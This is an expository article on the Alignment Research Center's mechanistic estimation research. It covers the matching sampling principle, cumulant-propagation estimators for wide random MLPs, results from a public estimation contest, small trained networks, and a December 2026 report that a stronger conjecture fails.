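The time and error limits match those of sampling 1/ε² random inputs. Suppose the output is 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error may be at most 0.25/10,000, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point. Only the requirement that G be "mechanistic" rules out sampling, and ARC has no formal definition of that term.

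The context c prevents π from just containing the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many to list in π, which is only about as long as θ. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, because a particular c could encode an arbitrary program that π doesn't describe.

A useful version of the principle also needs a source for π. In the "train and explain" version, a training algorithm turns random bits into weights, and an explaining algorithm with access to the same bits produces π in about the same time as training takes. ARC considers this acceptable even if it doubles the computation needed for training. Because the explaining algorithm is part of the design, G doesn't have to check whether π is true. The statement therefore no longer has to address the 2022 problem of people presenting only the arguments that favor one answer.

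According to a reply under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. The estimators should need no advice for randomly chosen quantities, and the advice for highly structured quantities should explain their structure.

### Why a deductive method might keep up

Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, but a simple argument from its structure gives an estimate of 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large can't be an accident in a circuit with so many inputs, so something in the structure must cause it. Several gates might share inputs, in which case π can record this. Or only the first 10 bits might matter, and by chance about 502 of their 1,024 combinations produce a 1. In that case, π identifies those bits, and G uses its time to try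 the combinations.

With time for only 512 runs, G can check half of the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. If the outputs behave like coin tosses, its expected squared error is 512 × 0.25 / 1,024², about 0.00012, compared with 0.25/512, or 0.00049, for sampling. The improvement is modest, which is why the general principle requires only that G do as well as sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they contain much more structure.

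In a footnote, ARC credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Worse Than Random" with a similar point. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows why a non-random algorithm does so badly that a random one looks better should be able to use that knowledge to build a non-random algorithm that beats both. The footnote explicitly links ARC's work to MIRI's founder, but the essay is about randomness in algorithms, not probabilities for unproved claims, and ARC doesn't present it as the origin of the principle.

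### Three conditions, each one in a million

In ARC's example of a catastrophe detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the harm rate p is 10⁻¹⁸. If each condition were tested on 100 million random inputs, it would occur about 100 times, so the estimate of its probability would have an error of around 10 percent. Multiplying the three estimates would give p with an error of around 17 percent, after 300 million runs in total. Estimating p equally accurately by sampling until all three conditions occurred together would require about 33 catastrophes, and therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs, or 100 billion times as many.

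With the same numbers, an estimator that always answers 0 meets the principle's error limit until the budget reaches about 10¹⁸ runs. Its squared error is p², or 10⁻³⁶, and the limit for N runs is about p/N. Matching sampling is therefore not enough for failures that sampling would never find. To be useful there, an estimator has to do far better than the principle requires. ARC believes its estimator will do so on structured networks, but that belief is separate from the principle.

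### Carrying cumulants through a random network

ARC started with problems that involve no training, where G should need no advice. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several, including estimating the share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The method adds one clause of the formula at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer. It roughly matches sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on all the problems except permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s.

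The main result so far concerns untrained neural networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer holds n numbers, where n is the width. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies these numbers by an n-by-n table of weights and replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal variables. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs. Most earlier theory of random networks averages over the weights instead, which would make this problem trivial because every output would average 0 by symmetry.

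The algorithm is a new form of ARC's cumulant propagation. It tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K through the network, layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights is easy to handle because it only forms weighted sums. ReLU is harder because it is neither a sum nor a product, so Wu and colleagues approximate it at each neuron with a polynomial fitted for normally distributed inputs with that neuron's mean and variance.

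For example, let two neurons have a joint normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and covariance 0.1. After ReLU, their covariance is

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1² × 0.08 + ... ≈ 0.0258.

Keeping only the first term gives 0.025, which is 3 percent too low. In a random network, covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, so the omitted terms matter less as the network gets wider. However, a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 1 here at any width. In that case the first term alone gives 0.25, but the variance after ReLU is 0.341.

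Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such cases separately, using powers of ReLU. In the example, the mean squared output is 0.5 and the mean output is 0.399, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number, a total of certain cumulants of order K + 1. Without these two adjustments, the error did not shrink as the width grew, and the algorithm couldn't compete with sampling. The 2022 rule of setting unknown cumulants to 0 therefore works here only because it is possible to show mathematically which cumulants are small.

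Wu and colleagues prove that their method keeps the squared error to order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², or n times as long. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU. It bounds the error averaged over random weights, and it guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough.

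### How the estimates compare with sampling

The experiments used ReLU and networks up to 256 neurons wide. To find the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. These are the results at width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
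| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The algorithm also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error under 30 percent. That many samples would usually miss such rare events. The algorithm beat the other methods tested for probabilities down to roughly two in 100 million. This result is much better than QLD's in 2024, and this time the estimate comes from the weights, but the networks were untrained.

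The estimates can also guide training because they vary smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The algorithms' main weakness is network depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adds that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

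ARC then launched a public contest to improve the estimates (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). It allowed any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In a participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), methods based on sampling did best. Tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The improvement from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The best published entries ran the network on random or evenly spread fixed inputs, and used calculations from the weights mainly to save computation. But the contest leaders, whose errors were far lower than any in the survey, did not publish their methods.

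These results are consistent with the matching sampling principle, which says only that a good enough estimator exists. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator can beat every sampling method, however sophisticated. *ARC progress update* argues for this by treating the sampler as a new network whose input is the sampler's random bits. Applied to that network, the principle implies that some estimator does at least as well as the sampler. The contest suggests that finding a good enough estimator is difficult even for networks with no learned structure.

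The second phase, which closed on October 17, 2026, used networks better suited to cumulant methods. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, which makes L/n an eighth of its first-phase value. If the conjectured scaling is right, the error limit for K = 3 is lower by a factor of 512.

### Networks that somebody has trained

Hilton compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the estimator each time training changes the weights. ARC doesn't have that step. After training, a few high-order cumulants can matter more than all the low-order ones, so an algorithm that stops at order K may leave out what the network has learned. Hilton suspects advice could identify the important cumulants. One suggestion is that the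 advice describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw.

By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the second layer of weights is trained. For these networks, the advice consists of coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believed an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients during training, but was still looking for an efficient way to turn them into an estimate.

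For fully trained networks, ARC has worked out only tiny examples, by hand. The smallest in ARC's *AlgZoo* has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs which is smaller. Its output depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients make the output always correct. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find this.

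ARC also roughly matched sampling on a 32-parameter network, by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. It then put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. One of them approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other neurons have too many connections to analyze this way. ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network a major breakthrough. By contrast, a random network with four layers of width 256 has over 300,000 weights.

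### A gambler with limited computing power

In June 2026 Winer tried to explain what ARC means by "mechanistic". The rule against extrapolating from examined cases to unexamined ones applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. If two neurons vary together on 100 samples, the estimator may not treat that as a general pattern. It may still examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

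Winer also describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that can't jointly produce deception. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but interactions between neurons could produce deception. The pieces should therefore be uncorrelated as well as simple. Many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated.

The word "subjectively" is necessary because the terms are often fixed numbers. It refers to the best guesses of Winer's gambler with limited computing power, who might, for instance, see no correlation between an election result and the trillionth digit of π. The subjective covariance of two claims A and B is then

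P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B),

with the gambler's probabilities. For two claims that logic settles, the actual truth values would always give 0, since each claim is simply true or false.

Winer illustrates a possible positive correlation with two open questions in computer science, whether P differs from NP and whether EXP differs from NEXP. Both ask whether some problems are harder to solve than to check, but the second allows exponentially more time. By a standard argument, if EXP differs from NEXP, then P differs from NP. Suppose a gambler who knows this assigns a probability of 90 percent to EXP differing from NEXP and 95 percent to P differing from NP. The probability that both are true is then 90 percent, and the covariance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.045.

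This is logical uncertainty, though Winer doesn't use the term or any result from MIRI. The gambler is unsure of facts that are already settled, and the calculation uses the law about implication that MIRI's predecessors started from. ARC couldn't simply use a logical inductor as its gambler, because a logical inductor would bet that a pattern in the digits or neurons it had seen would continue, which Winer's rule forbids. Both lines of work use a bounded gambler, but they differ on what it may learn from. ARC has not yet formally defined its gambler.

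### The Liouville function and the Riemann hypothesis

Winer uses the Liouville function λ to show how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. The value λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(1), λ(2), ..., λ(N), where N = 2³⁰ (a little over a billion), after calculating only m of these values.

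A sampler adds up the m values and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator initially assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values are uncorrelated, so its initial estimate is 0. Calculating one value doesn't change its estimates of the others, so it adds up the m values and divides by N.

With m = 1,000, the sampler's typical error is about 3 percentage points. If the values behave like coin tosses, the mechanistic estimator's typical error is about 1/√N, or 0.003 percentage points, even if it calculates none of the values. Sampling would need about a billion values to do as well. But the mechanistic estimator's accuracy depends on the coin-toss assumption. If the true average were 0.1, its estimate would stay near 0 until someone found out why the average was higher.

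Extrapolation can also mislead here. In 1919 George Pólya raised the possibility that the running total λ(1) + ... + λ(N) is never positive for N ≥ 2. The first exception is N = 906,150,257, so hundreds of millions of checks would have supported the wrong conclusion.

Winer wrote in June 2026 that mathematicians had proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run, and that the lack of correlation was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof found with AI settled that hypothesis in November. One of its standard equivalent forms is that for every δ above 0 there is a constant C such that, for all N,

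|λ(1) + λ(2) + ... + λ(N)| ≤ C × N^(1/2 + δ).

The positive and negative values therefore cancel almost as well as coin tosses would. Dividing by N shows that the estimate of 0 has an error of at most C × N^(δ − 1/2), so the mechanistic estimate is now provably good for large enough N. The bound doesn't determine how large N must be, because C can be anything.

To see what this implies about correlation, square the sum. Each λ(i)² is 1, so

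(λ(1) + ... + λ(N))² = N + the sum of λ(i) × λ(j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The left side is at most C² × N^(1 + 2δ), and there are about N² ordered pairs, so the average product of two different values is tiny. Winer was right in the sense that the values of two numbers picked at random are almost uncorrelated.

However, this is an average over all pairs, and particular kinds of pairs could still be correlated. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each odd position in a sequence and copies the result to the next position. The total still grows only like √N, but half of all neighboring pairs always agree. Sarvadaman Chowla's separate conjecture, which the Riemann hypothesis isn't known to imply, includes the claim that neighboring values of λ are uncorrelated.

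The values of λ are not fully independent, because λ(a × b) = λ(a) × λ(b). For example, λ(2) and λ(3) are both −1, so λ(6) is +1. A gambler can treat the values as unrelated only when working out their relationships would take too much computation. The estimate of 0 still holds because it only requires the +1s and −1s to cancel.

### A stronger conjecture fails

On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported the end of an attempt to do without the undefined word "mechanistic". They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, by a particular measure. After m samples, the expected squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/m. Adding this up over growing budgets gives a multiple of

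1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...,

which grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can keep this "cumulative squared error" finite. An error that shrank like 1/(m × (ln m)²) would be small enough, for example, so the required improvement is only logarithmic.

If the conjecture had been true, ARC might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for ones with a finite total. That is a purely formal property, which AI systems handle much better than an informal one. ARC did find such estimators for several problems:

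- the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula;
- the result of multiplying and summing certain large random arrays, called tensors;
- the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, even when someone chooses the operations to be as difficult as possible.

Then an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between the two organizations, found a counterexample. In outline, each input follows a path through a long series of random maps, and larger and larger groups of inputs share the same map as the series goes on. ARC checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample applies to a version of the conjecture about random functions that an algorithm can only query. ARC may need to assume that certain problems are hard to extend it to ordinary computation, so Hilton and colleagues say only that the main conjecture is very likely false.

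Hilton and colleagues believe the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only matching sampling, not improving on it. Their confidence in the principle fell only slightly, but their hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it fell further. The substitute was also flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often achieve the same improvement over sampling without being mechanistic.

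The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now consider it a strategic mistake, because they should have expected AI systems to be able to solve such a formal problem soon. ARC has shifted toward conceptual work and preparing for more capable AI. Some of that conceptual work is unavoidable, because a computer can't check a proof or disproof of the matching sampling principle until somebody defines "mechanistic".

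Christiano, a co-author of the December note, had returned to ARC as executive director earlier in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the agenda as two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding the explanation of a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely to be right, citing the experience of mathematicians and physicists and Gowers's no-coincidence principle, but gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent. If the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
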